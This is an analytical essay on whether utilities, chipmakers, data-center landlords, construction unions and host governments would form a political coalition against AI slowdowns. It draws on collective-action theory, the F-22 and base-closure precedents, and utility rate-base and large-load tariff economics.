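# Utilities, Chipmakers, Landlords and Local Governments as a Coalition Against AI Slowdowns

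## The claim and the kinds of slowdown it covers

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. Technology companies have been building them rapidly since about 2023, along with the power supply and chip capacity they need. Most of the money comes from hyperscalers (operators of very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta) and from AI labs (such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable, or "frontier", models). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts that those four hyperscalers had given investors by late October 2026, for a total of $720–740 billion in capital spending for the year. Not all of that is for AI. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025), a post from an engineers' society, puts the AI share at roughly 75% for a group of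 five that also includes Oracle.

Power utilities, chipmakers, equipment suppliers, landlords who lease out data centers, construction unions, and the towns and states that host the sites all earn money from the AI buildout. The claim is that they will therefore resist measures that slow AI, and that together they make a slowdown politically harder than it would be if only the AI companies stood to lose.

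Several writers have made similar arguments. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. One of the political ones is large investments that assume continued progress, such as the data-center buildout. But in his account, the AI companies do the lobbying, not their suppliers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) emphasizes capital that companies have already committed, and cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on AI policy, told ChinaTalk that no politician will pass a policy that crashes the stock market on their watch.

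None of these three arguments needs a utility or an electricians' union to do anything at all. A senator who worries about voters' retirement accounts can vote against a pause with no lobbyist in the room. The claim about suppliers adds organized political action, and that addition needs evidence of its own. Set out in full, the claim has five premises:

1. The buildout pays many groups outside the AI companies.
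2. A slowdown would cut that income.
3. The groups organize to protect it.
4. Their organizing changes decisions.
5. It outweighs the opposition that the buildout itself creates.

Premise 1 is easy to show but supports little, since almost every large industry pays many outsiders. Premise 4 is much harder to show, because a lobby can want an outcome without having produced it. Cama (2026), in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, writes that intense lobbying is at least holding off demands for a national construction halt. His evidence is that congressional leaders in both parties have not endorsed a halt, but they would also not have endorsed one if they had never liked the idea.

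Premise 5 faces considerable opposition. Cama reports that New York has enacted a statewide halt on large data centers. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a law firm's briefing from May, counted more than 100 localities that had adopted halts over the previous year. The firm took that count from a press release by sponsors of a national halt, so it should be treated with some caution. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that top Republicans think they could lose the Senate over data centers alone.

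Nearly all the evidence on these premises is American, partly because US law requires lobbyists to file public reports each quarter, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026. It is also weighted heavily toward fights over buildings. A group that defeats a construction ban in its county has not shown that it would, or could, stop a limit on training frontier models.

### One dollar through the chain

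AI labs usually rent computing power from a hyperscaler or another cloud company that builds the data centers. Oracle, for example, builds for OpenAI and Meta, and International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* gives Oracle's contracted future revenue as $664 billion. The labs' rent repays the cloud companies' construction spending, so adding the two together would count the same money twice.

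The cloud company then spends most of its infrastructure money on servers. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in late 2025 that 60% of its infrastructure spending went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking gear, according to Fierce Network's *Cloud Q3 snapshot*. Chips are the most expensive part of an AI server, so chipmakers such as Nvidia probably receive the largest share. A company that leases its buildings would report a different split.

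The cloud company pays equipment suppliers for switches, cooling systems, transformers and backup power out of the remaining 40 cents. Demand is strong enough that Axios describes the hyperscalers as the main competition for anyone else who wants land, cooling systems or turbines.

Hyperscalers often lease data centers from landlords, who build the shell, arrange the power and collect rent for years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that six hyperscalers have roughly $1.5 trillion in lease obligations, on top of nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments. The landlords' income therefore depends more on whether tenants keep paying than on this year's construction.

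A utility sells electricity month after month once the chips are running, and regulators let it earn a return on what it has invested in plants and lines, known as its rate base. A single customer can now justify a very large investment. Entergy Louisiana is building a 100-mile, $1.2 billion line for one Meta campus, and a transmission company in Wisconsin has proposed a $1.4 billion line for a site that Vantage Data Centers plans in Port Washington. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) gives both examples and adds that a guaranteed customer of this size shifts planning risk away from utilities and regulators.

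Construction workers earn money from data centers while the sites are being built. An official of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, estimated for Fortune (2026) that data centers account for at least 40% of its members' hours. A spokesperson put the figure at 50% or more for Local 26 of the electricians' union, in the Washington area. These are the unions' own estimates, and both places are centers of the boom, so the figures don't describe the trades as a whole.

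The last recipient is the county treasury, which can tax the property and sometimes the equipment. Brookings, a think tank, finds that data centers can bring in meaningful tax revenue, but that secretive site selection leads states and localities to bid against each other. They often bid with tax breaks. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that Virginia exempts operators who meet its investment and job criteria from sales tax on computer equipment. That equipment accounts for most of the spending.

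### Measures that people call slowing AI

At least six different measures go under this name, and they stop different things.

| Measure | What it restricts | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause in frontier training | Training runs above a set size or capability, for a fixed or open-ended time | Running existing models for users; usually construction |
| Slower capability improvement | The pace at which labs make their best models better | Deployment, and some training |
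| Construction moratorium | Approving or building new data centers in one place, for a time | Training and use at existing sites; building elsewhere |
| Cost-allocation rule | Nothing directly; it settles who pays for the power plants and lines that data centers need | Everything, at a different price |
| Limit on chip sales | Sales to particular countries or kinds of buyer | Sales to everyone else |
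| Audits or licensing | Training or release until a developer passes a check | Whatever passes |

A frontier slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which labs train or improve their most capable models, whether the labs choose it or a government requires it. It can be a pause in training or a slower pace of improvement. The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts this history.

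Barnett describes a much more detailed version. States would ban training runs above a threshold of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. People could keep using existing models, which he recommends partly because it makes the ban politically easier. Under such a rule, a utility would still sell power to existing data centers. But Barnett adds that governments might not trust the monitoring, and that as a last resort they might switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The utility would then lose those sales, even though most people would still call the policy a training pause.

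Leicht prefers a milder version, a coordinated slowdown in which labs would move some computing power from training to inference, the running of finished models for users. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for broadly similar pacing in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Leicht contrasts his version with an indefinite pause that strips the chips out of the data centers, which he thinks would wreck the stock market, and with a pause on deployment, which he considers the likelier political response to mass unemployment. A deployment pause would in some ways be the opposite of a training pause, because labs could keep improving models in-house but would lose the customers whose payments are supposed to cover the cost of the data centers.

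He also points out that the moratoriums now under discussion would pause construction, not AI development. For example, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt new and upgraded data centers of 20 megawatts or more nationwide, but labs could keep training at existing sites. Over a few years, a shortage of new capacity would probably slow them as well, and Axios lists this among the consequences of local opposition. A moratorium would therefore slow frontier AI indirectly, and only weakly if companies can build in another state or in Australia.

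Cost-allocation rules are even further from a slowdown. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which a House committee approved in July 2026, would direct states to consider whether they need new policies to keep data centers from raising electricity rates. The stricter GRID Act would require new data centers to build their own power generation. These bills could make some projects too expensive, but they would not forbid any.

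Who loses revenue from a restriction on chip sales depends on how it is designed. An export ban closes a whole market to the chipmaker. Barnett instead proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases and steering them toward renting from the cloud, so that chips stay in a few large data centers that governments can track. Under that rule, a chipmaker might sell nearly as many chips, and hyperscalers might gain customers.

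*From AGI to ASI* (2026) groups audits and licensing with mandatory evaluations as conditions that a developer must meet before it scales up further. It lists moratoria and capability caps separately, as deliberate slowdowns. A lab that passes its audit loses some time and money, but audits would hardly affect suppliers unless labs began to fail them.

A single measure can affect these groups unevenly, as it did in Oldham County, Kentucky. The county put an indefinite moratorium on applications to build data centers and dropped a clause that would have exempted pending applications. A developer who had applied for permits for a 100-megawatt facility gave up on building there, Troutman Pepper Locke reports. Local contractors lost potential work, and the county lost whatever tax revenue the site would have generated. A chipmaker may well have lost nothing, because the same chips could go into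 a building somewhere else.

### Exposure and gain

A group's gains from the boom are easy to find in its accounts. Its exposure to a particular slowdown is the income it would lose if that slowdown happened, which can be much smaller than its gains. Washington Examiner's *Advantages and drawbacks emerge from US data center expansion* quotes a description of utilities as "big winners" that are growing for the first time in a very long while. This describes what utilities gain, but not what they would lose if labs stopped training larger models next year while keeping their existing data centers busy.

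At least half of Local 26's hours are in data centers. If, hypothetically, a moratorium stopped all of that work and other projects took up half of the idle hours, the local would lose a quarter of its total hours rather than half. Sean McGarvey, who heads the national federation of building trades unions, told Fortune that the unions' growth also comes from power plants and federally subsidized factories. But some of those power plants are being built because of data centers, so a moratorium could affect them too.

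How much a supplier would lose in a slowdown depends partly on its contracts. The purchase commitments and leases that hyperscalers have signed might protect suppliers for years, since a buyer who slows down may still owe the money. If a legal ban lets the buyer out of the contract, the supplier loses that protection and has far more reason to fight the ban. Outsiders seldom see the contract terms that determine whether a supplier is protected.

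Exposure to a slowdown also depends on what would have happened without one. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November 2026 survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If investors are about to force cuts, suppliers would lose less from a government slowdown than this year's order books suggest.

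### Coalition and aligned interests

A coalition is a set of groups that act together by agreement. Groups that merely want the same outcome have aligned interests, and most of what people describe as an AI coalition might be no more than that. According to Cama, more than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups reported lobbying the federal government on data centers in the second quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. They include utilities, technology companies, real estate developers and construction unions, as well as the Sierra Club. We can learn from this list who cares about data centers, but very little about who is working with whom.

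Utilities and technology companies both want data centers to get built, but they have different reasons to care who pays for the wires. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, opposed the Ratepayer Protection Act after lawmakers narrowed it to data centers and left out other large users of electricity. A lobbyist for public and cooperative utilities told Cama that utilities want an orderly structure that protects their ratepayers and still lets them serve data centers. Utility Dive describes the same tension more generally, reporting that many utilities are pushing back against demand forecasts that they consider speculative.

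Aligned interests can still matter a great deal without an agreement. If a utility, a union and a county each oppose a bill for their own reasons, a legislator hears three objections even if the groups never coordinated. But groups without an agreement have no obligation to help one another, and lawmakers can win one of them over, for example by guaranteeing that the utility recovers its costs or by letting half-built projects finish. Leicht sees a similar weakness among the opponents of AI. People who fear for their jobs, people who fear catastrophe and people who object to a nearby data center can all call for a pause, but they would write quite different laws.

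## Why widely spread contracts create political defenders, and when they do not

A group can have a great deal at stake and still not act, as Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When an industry wins a tariff or defeats a bill, every firm in it benefits, including those that contributed nothing to the campaign. A self-interested member of a large group will therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free riding, and if every member does this, there is no campaign. Small groups have less trouble with free riding because a single member's share of the gain can be large enough to cover the cost of the whole campaign.

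According to Olson, one member of a group has reason to pay for an entire campaign when that member's share of the gain exceeds the campaign's cost. This condition is F × V > C, where V is the total gain to the group, F is the fraction that goes to that member, and C is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose a new rule would let five equal firms collect an extra $60 million a year from 5 million households, and that a campaign for the rule costs $3 million. Each firm gains $12 million a year, so any one of them could pay for the campaign alone and come out $9 million ahead in the first year. Each household loses $12 a year, which is probably less than the value of an afternoon spent reading about the rule. The firms are therefore much more likely to organize, even though the households lose as much in total as the firms gain.

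If the same $60 million went to 1,000 equal suppliers, each would gain $60,000, and none would spend $3 million to protect it. This weakens the idea that spreading contracts widely creates political defenders. Its supporters usually mean that more suppliers in more districts give more legislators a reason to care. That may be true, but someone still has to organize the suppliers. A dominant firm could do it, because a company with 30% of the gain, or $18 million, would still pay for the whole $3 million campaign. It could also bring its suppliers to meet their own representatives. Olson noticed that the largest member of a small group tends to carry a disproportionate share of the cost, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Among AI suppliers, a company like Nvidia or a large utility could be the dominant firm, and a small maker of cooling equipment could benefit without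 contributing.

Large groups can also lobby if they already have an organization for some other reason. Olson's main example is the American Medical Association, which attracted doctors with medical journals and help against malpractice suits, and could then use its membership in politics. Construction unions are similar. They exist to bargain over wages and supply trained workers, so they don't have to solve the free-rider problem again for each data center.

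Olson thought business as a whole had much less political power than single industries. He observed that single industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of people, while business in general failed to stop social-welfare legislation or progressive taxation. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied half its money, and some observers considered its support for a cause a "kiss of death". On national questions, business also faced other organized groups, such as labor. By this reasoning, data-center suppliers should do well when they ask for a sales-tax exemption that few voters have heard of, but worse in a national argument over whether to slow AI.

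### Industries that seek regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. His leading example was the quota on imported oil, which he said cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. He thought voters would reject the quota in a direct, informed vote, but they never get one. A legislator who refuses favors to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents, and people who each saved a few dollars aren't grateful enough to keep that legislator in office.

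A supplier might therefore support some limits on AI. Stigler would expect an established firm to like a licensing rule that new entrants struggle to meet, but to dislike a cap that applies equally to everyone.

Stigler also tested how much influence an industry has when another group opposes it. In the early 1930s, every state limited the weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railroads. Trucks threatened the railroads most on short hauls, while farmers with trucks wanted generous limits. Stigler compared the 48 states and found that the limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. The railroads clearly had influence, but farmers seem to have checked it where they had many trucks.

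Stigler's second test, on which occupations obtained state licensing and when, was less successful. He conceded that the results were "not robust", and more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses of his article, starting with overclaiming. The trucking result is probably more useful here, because data centers also have opponents who can organize.

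### Programs that build their own support

Olson and Stigler start from groups that already have an interest. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviews research on how policies create such groups. A program pays people, who then organize to keep and enlarge it. After Congress first made Civil War pensions more generous, for example, veterans organized to demand further improvements. A lobby that is weak in a program's early years may therefore become strong later.

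Pierson also describes a less visible process, which he calls lock-in. People make commitments because of a policy, and those commitments make the policy hard to reverse. Postwar housing and transport policy encouraged Americans to settle in suburbs, which then limited what governments could do about energy or school desegregation. Workers who pay for current retirees through Social Security would have to pay for both their parents' retirement and their own if the country moved to private pensions. Pierson thinks this double payment made any major privatization unthinkable under Reagan, whereas Britain could make a large shift because its earnings-related scheme was less mature.

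Lock-in is hard to study because a policy that nobody dares to challenge produces no fight to observe. If suppliers hardly lobby against a frontier slowdown, they may not care much about it, or they may not yet expect anyone to try one. Pierson admits that examples of these effects are easy to find, but that it is unknown how often they occur. He also notes that policies can mobilize opponents. The regulatory laws of the late 1960s and early 1970s covered many industries at once, which led companies with little else in common to organize together.

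The nearest precedent for the AI supply chain is the network that formed around the car, which Unruh (2000) describes in *Understanding carbon lock-in*. Unruh argues that industrial economies kept burning fossil fuels, even when cheaper or cleaner options seemed to exist, because a technology and the institutions around it grow up together and support each other. The car needed fuel, rubber, glass and roads, and the businesses that supplied them came to depend on the car. Associations of cement makers, rubber companies, paving-brick makers, road builders and motorists all lobbied American officials for roads. Unruh credits this network, few of whose members made cars, with getting the government to undertake massive road-building projects.

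Political support for such a system need not extend to the company at its center. Unruh points out that the US government sued General Motors under antitrust law while continuing to build roads and protect oil supplies. A politician could likewise attack OpenAI and still want the data centers.

Unruh describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and Unruh (2002) argues that escaping it may require forces from outside the system. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, add that energy systems are especially prone to it because they need a lot of capital and last a long time. AI infrastructure only partly fits this description. Transmission lines last for decades, but companies replace AI chips after several years, so they must repeatedly decide whether to buy more. Slowing those purchases should be easier than closing a highway system, at least for the buyer.

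### Defense contracts and votes in Congress

Military procurement is the best place to test these ideas. Congress holds public votes on individual weapons, and the contracts can be traced to specific locations, so researchers can compare members' votes with the amount of defense work in their districts or states.

A district with a missile plant may also have voters who favor a strong military for other reasons, which complicates the comparison. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) compared House votes on the defense budget in Reagan's first year with what each district's residents had thought about defense spending during the 1980 campaign. He estimated that public demand for more spending added almost $17 billion, or about 10%, to the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal year 1982. A researcher who ignored opinion could easily attribute some of those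 votes to contracts. But defense jobs may be part of why voters favored the spending.

Studies that accounted for the ideology of members of Congress mostly found that contracts had a small effect on their votes. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony examined Senate votes on an antiballistic-missile system between 1968 and 1970 and concluded that ideology mattered much more than economic benefits to a senator's state. Kenneth Mayer made the broadest such study in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), comparing the location of contracts and subcontracts with congressional votes on weapons programs. Ideology again predicted the votes much better than local contracts did, and Mayer found little evidence that spreading subcontracts around the country won additional support.

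Rebecca Thorpe argues in *The American Warfare State* that earlier studies may have understated the influence of defense contracts because they generally assumed that defense money matters equally to every district that has the plants to receive it. She argues that a district with few other industries depends on that money much more than a district with a diverse economy and the same amount of defense work.

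Researchers have also had trouble tracing where the money goes. A contract awarded to a company in one state can pay for work in ten others. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2025), in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending*, use newly available data on defense subcontracts to study how subcontracting changes the regional effects of federal spending. Older studies had much poorer subcontract data. If they assigned money to the wrong districts, they would tend to understate its connection with votes.

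So the older findings are reasonable evidence that a few small subcontracts in every district won't protect a weapon, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a large plant in a town that depends on it will lead the town's representative to defend the weapon.

### The F-22

Lockheed Martin, which built the F-22 stealth fighter, counted more than 1,000 suppliers in 44 states and said the program supported 95,000 jobs, directly or indirectly. In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates nevertheless recommended ending production at 187 aircraft.

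The plane's supporters fought back, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 13 to 11 to add $1.75 billion for seven more aircraft. Two of the most prominent defenders were Saxby Chambliss, a Republican from Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the plane, and Christopher Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney built its engines. President Obama threatened to veto the bill if it included the money. In July, the full Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the funding.

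The plane had suppliers in 44 states, which have 88 senators, but only 40 senators supported it. One reason is that the work was spread thinly. By Lockheed's own figures, the program supported about 95 jobs per supplier, and many of those suppliers had other customers. Chambliss and Dodd had much more to protect.

The other reason is that Gates was buying more F-35s. He told reporters that direct employment on the F-22 would fall from 24,000 in 2009 to 13,000 in 2011, while employment on the F-35 would rise from 38,000 to 82,000. Lockheed was the main contractor for both planes, and Pratt & Whitney built engines for both. Lockheed had the most reason to organize everyone else against the cut, but it had other work coming, and its executives said soon after the announcement that they would accept the decision. The extra F-35 work did little to help suppliers that made parts only for the F-22.

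Defenders won a similar fight over the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it in 1989, but Congress kept funding it year after year, and the military still flies it. Major plants in Texas and Pennsylvania gave the V-22 large local stakes. But the Marine Corps also wanted the aircraft badly, whereas the Air Force's leaders publicly supported Gates's decision on the F-22. Neither case shows how much the contracts did on their own, but both suggest that local defenders do better when somebody with authority can also say that the country needs the program.

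### Closing military bases

Closing a military base is politically harder than canceling a fighter jet. The base's workers live nearby, everyone in town knows who employs them, and a small town may have nothing to replace it. In 1977, Congress required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers and study the environmental effects before closing a large base, and for the next decade the Pentagon closed almost none. Most members of Congress could agree that the country had too many bases, but each could fight to keep their own and expect colleagues to do the same.

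Congress found a way around this in 1988 and refined it in 1990. Under the later law, the defense secretary proposes a list of closures, based on published criteria. An independent commission visits bases, holds hearings and can change the list. The president must accept or reject the whole list. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution rejecting them all within 45 days. Members can't amend the list to save one base, and because the president can veto the resolution, they would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to stop the closures.

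The procedure prevents members from trading protection for one another's bases. It also gives them political cover, because a representative can denounce a closure, vote against the list and lose, and voters will have a hard time finding anyone in Congress to blame. Most members have no major closure in their districts and can let the list pass. In 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's list. The four rounds between 1988 and 1995 led to the closure of 97 major bases.

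Local defenders still took their case to the base-closure commission, which in 2005 spared Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota and the submarine base in New London, Connecticut, among others. The procedure can overcome opposition to particular closures, but Congress must first authorize each round of closures, and during the 2010s it repeatedly refused the Pentagon's requests for another one.

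A procedure for AI modeled on the one for military base closures might have an independent body set limits on training, which would take effect unless Congress rejected all of them together. This would make it harder for each industry to win its own exemption. But it might not produce the same majority in Congress, because a base-closure list leaves most districts alone, while a limit that reduced demand for data centers across the country could affect many districts at once.

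### Which conditions AI suppliers meet

These cases suggest that widely spread contracts protect a program when the losses from cutting it are visible, near, concentrated, and not offset by other work. AI suppliers meet some of these conditions, and which ones they meet depends heavily on the kind of slowdown.

Pierson draws on the political scientist Douglas Arnold to explain visibility: voters have to notice a change in their lives and connect it to a government decision, which is less likely when many steps lie in between. A construction moratorium can send an electrician home within days, and everyone on the site will know why. A limit on frontier training would take longer to affect the same electrician. A lab might rent less computing power, its cloud provider might cancel an expansion, and two years later a contractor might fail to win the job that the electrician would have worked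 on. The electrician might never connect the lost work to the limit. Investors would notice a loss much sooner, since share prices could fall on the day the limit was announced.

People respond more readily to a loss when they are in touch with others who have suffered the same one, as neighbors or members of a trade usually are. Arnold calls this proximity. Union locals and county governments fit the description better than chipmakers do, because much of the work of making advanced chips is done in Taiwan, by people who generally don't vote in congressional elections. Chipmakers would have to rely more on their size and on arguments about the national interest.

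Losses can be concentrated in a company or in a place. A utility that builds a billion-dollar line for one campus depends heavily on that customer, and a rural county may come to depend on one taxpayer. Both are like a town that depends on a military base. Most AI suppliers probably have more customers, so they are more like the F-22's small subcontractors.

The offset condition may be the weakest part of the case. Other buyers already compete with hyperscalers for turbines and cooling equipment, so some manufacturers could fill part of the gap if AI orders fell. But specialized AI chips have far fewer alternative uses. A slowdown that moved computing power from training to serving customers could also keep the same suppliers busy with different work, as the F-35 did.

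Defense is an imperfect comparison because it is funded differently. The F-22's supporters needed Congress to vote for more planes, whereas private companies pay for most of the AI buildout, which will continue if Congress does nothing. Suppliers who oppose a legal slowdown only have to prevent a new law from passing, which is usually easier than getting a budget through. But private funding also means that a lab or hyperscaler can slow down on its own. If it orders less next year, within the terms of its contracts, suppliers can't restore the spending by defeating a bill or lobbying a senator.

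Defense companies can also choose subcontractors to win support in Congress. *Foreign Aid and Domestic Politics* models this strategy in American foreign aid. An agency can spread contracts across districts to win support for a larger budget, but the aid then does less for development. Data-center developers look for power, land and favorable taxes, and have less reason to pay for inefficient locations to gain votes. Their political support will therefore be strong in some states and weak in others, unless they start choosing sites for political reasons.

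Data centers also have neighbors who may object to the noise or to higher electricity bills. A factory making F-22 parts could annoy its neighbors too, but ending the program would not have lowered their electricity bills. A representative with a large data center in the district may hear from both supporters and opponents, and the opponents can include far more voters. The politics are closer to Stigler's example of railroads and farmers than to the F-22 program.

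## Electric utilities and the return on new power investment

An investor-owned utility is a private company that usually has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its area. Its customers can't switch to a competitor, so a state commission decides how much it can charge them. The commission lets the utility recover its costs and earn a return on its rate base, in roughly this way:

1. The utility raises money for a power plant or a line, partly by borrowing and partly from its shareholders.
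2. Once the plant or line is in service, its cost enters the rate base.
3. The commission sets prices that should cover operating costs, taxes, interest on the debt, an allowed return for shareholders, and depreciation, which repays the investment over its life.
4. As customers repay the investment, its value in the rate base shrinks, and the utility earns less on it each year.

The utility generally passes on fuel costs without a markup, so in the long run its profit depends much more on how much it has invested than on how much electricity it sells.

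Suppose a utility invests $1 billion in a plant, half of it borrowed and half from shareholders, and the commission allows a 10% return on the shareholders' half. The profit in the first year is $1 billion × 50% × 10%, or $50 million. If the debt costs 5%, the plant lasts 40 years and the income tax rate is 21%, customers also pay about $25 million in interest, $25 million in depreciation and $13 million in tax, for a total of about $113 million before fuel costs. After depreciation, the profit drops to $48.75 million in the second year, so a utility has to keep building to increase its profits.

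Data centers give a utility a reason to build, and building has become much more expensive. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* quotes a managing director at the investment firm Carlyle as saying that a gas plant now costs more than $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago. On the assumptions above, a 1,000-megawatt plant would have earned its owner $50 million in the first year at the old price and would earn $150 million at the new one.

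If AI slows before construction starts and the utility cancels the $1 billion plant, it loses the $50 million a year, but its shareholders keep their $500 million and can invest it elsewhere. If a similarly risky investment would pay them 8%, they are only $10 million a year worse off. Managers may mind the cancellation more than this suggests, because they often promise investors steady growth in earnings. The loss can be far larger if AI slows after the utility has built the plant.

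### If the data center never arrives

Utility Dive points out that utilities plan over decades, while most of the AI demand has appeared since late 2022. It adds that customers this large would be hard to replace. If the plant in the example is ready but its data center never opens, someone still has to cover roughly $113 million in the first year, minus whatever the utility can earn by selling the power to others.

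Shareholders pay if the commission decides that the investment was imprudent or that customers shouldn't pay for a plant they don't use. The utility then earns no return on the investment and may never recover the $500 million, but it still owes its lenders. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, warned in July 2024 that utilities could benefit from data centers but would face credit risks without protective contracts, Utility Dive reported.

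Other ratepayers pay if the commission lets the utility keep the plant in its rate base. A commission that approved the plant on the strength of a reasonable forecast will have trouble calling it imprudent later. The first year's cost, spread evenly over 2 million customers, would be about $57 each, and shareholders would lose little or nothing. MacCarthy and Klaus, in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, warn that this could happen if the boom turns out to be a bubble.

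If the developer has signed a contract with a minimum bill, it must pay for a set share of the capacity it reserved, even if it doesn't use that capacity. If the minimum were 85% of the $113 million, the developer would owe about $96 million and everyone else would cover the remaining $17 million.

In late 2025, Georgia Power reported that its pipeline of large customers had shrunk by 6 gigawatts in a quarter, and 33 projects had dropped out since 2023. The state commission's staff warned that the company was trying to build power plants for customers who might never come. But signed contracts had risen slightly, according to Energy Central's *Georgia Power's large load pipeline shrinks by 6 GW*, so the lost projects may have been mostly ones that nobody should have counted.

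### Virginia's large-load tariff

Dominion Energy serves the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia. Dominion estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia utility sold last year, according to Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest*. Virginia's regulators have created a separate class for very large customers, called GS-5, which is an example of a large-load tariff.

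A Dominion customer that signs a contract in or after January 2027 must commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Enverus Intelligence's *Prove It* (2026) reports that Dominion bills the customer for at least 85% of its contracted transmission and distribution capacity, even if the customer uses less. Regulators set the minimum for power plant capacity at 60%.

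If the tenant of a 200-megawatt campus trains fewer models than planned and draws only 80 megawatts, Dominion still bills the campus for 170 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 120 megawatts of generation. Dominion loses some revenue from electricity sales, but much of it would have gone to fuel, on which the utility makes no profit. If the developer goes bankrupt, Dominion can draw on collateral of up to $300 million. Under some tariffs, such as AEP Ohio's, a customer who ends the contract early also pays an exit fee.

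The protection lasts 14 years, after which the data center is free to leave. If a $1 billion plant lasts 40 years, customers will have repaid only 35% of it by then, leaving $650 million in the rate base. A short pause in AI training would barely reduce Dominion's income from existing contracts, but a permanent drop in demand could leave its other customers or its shareholders with a large bill in the 2040s.

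These rules also discourage developers from reserving power they may never use. London Economics (2025) describes duplicate requests as a cheap, low-risk strategy for developers, who can apply to several utilities and keep whichever site works out. Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began requiring financial security for new connections. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* reports that the data-center demand Exelon considered highly likely then fell from 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 11 in the second quarter of 2026.

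Rystad Energy finds that such rules already cover states with more than half of the country's planned capacity, and expects them to affect speculative projects for longer than temporary moratoriums will. But *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the utility profit model is complicating the effort. A utility that earns a return on whatever it builds has less reason to question a forecast that justifies building more.

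### How much investment depends on data centers

American utilities planned to invest $1.1 trillion through 2029, according to an October 2025 CNBC report summarized in Energy Central's *Utilities grapple with a multibillion question*. Enverus Intelligence puts the planned investment at $103 billion for Duke Energy and $65 billion for Sempra, which owns the Texas transmission company Oncor.

Not all of this spending depends on AI. Utilities would be replacing old equipment and protecting lines from storms and wildfires even without it. Exelon told analysts that its $41 billion plan through 2029 was unchanged after its likely data-center demand had dropped by almost 40%. Either it had never counted on most of that demand, or it had other projects to spend the money on. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), in California, has a $73 billion plan, but its chief executive described a "no big bets"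 strategy focused on upgrading existing equipment, according to Energy Central's *PG&E avoids ‘big bets’ as data center demand softens*.

Dominion probably depends on data centers much more. Their 28% share of its sales may even understate this dependence, because utilities build new plants mainly to meet growth, and data centers can account for a far larger share of growth than of total sales. Grist reports that analysts found data centers used about 23% of Oregon's electricity in 2025 but were associated with about 96% of the growth in sales since 2020. The columnist Peter Kelly-Detwiler noted that in December 2024 Dominion had more than 40 gigawatts of data-center contracts at various stages, while its record peak demand was just over 23 gigawatts. Dominion could not have planned to serve all of that new demand, but even a fraction of it would transform the company.

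Utilities also have to raise much of the money before data centers start paying. Enverus Intelligence reports that Duke's cash flow in 2025 was 14.8% of its debt, slightly below the 15% that Moody's wants for Duke's rating, and that Duke's plan needs about $10 billion from shareholders between 2027 and 2030. Entergy, which is building the line for Meta in Louisiana, has already contracted for more than 40% of the new equity it needs over the same years. A slowdown in 2027 could reduce how much Duke has to raise, but one in 2030 might leave it in debt without the customers it had borrowed to serve.

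### The 191 gigawatts at risk

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio in November 2026, after candidates in all three states had promised pauses on new data centers. Two weeks later, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk. Texas, Ohio and Georgia have the most at stake, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden 2026).

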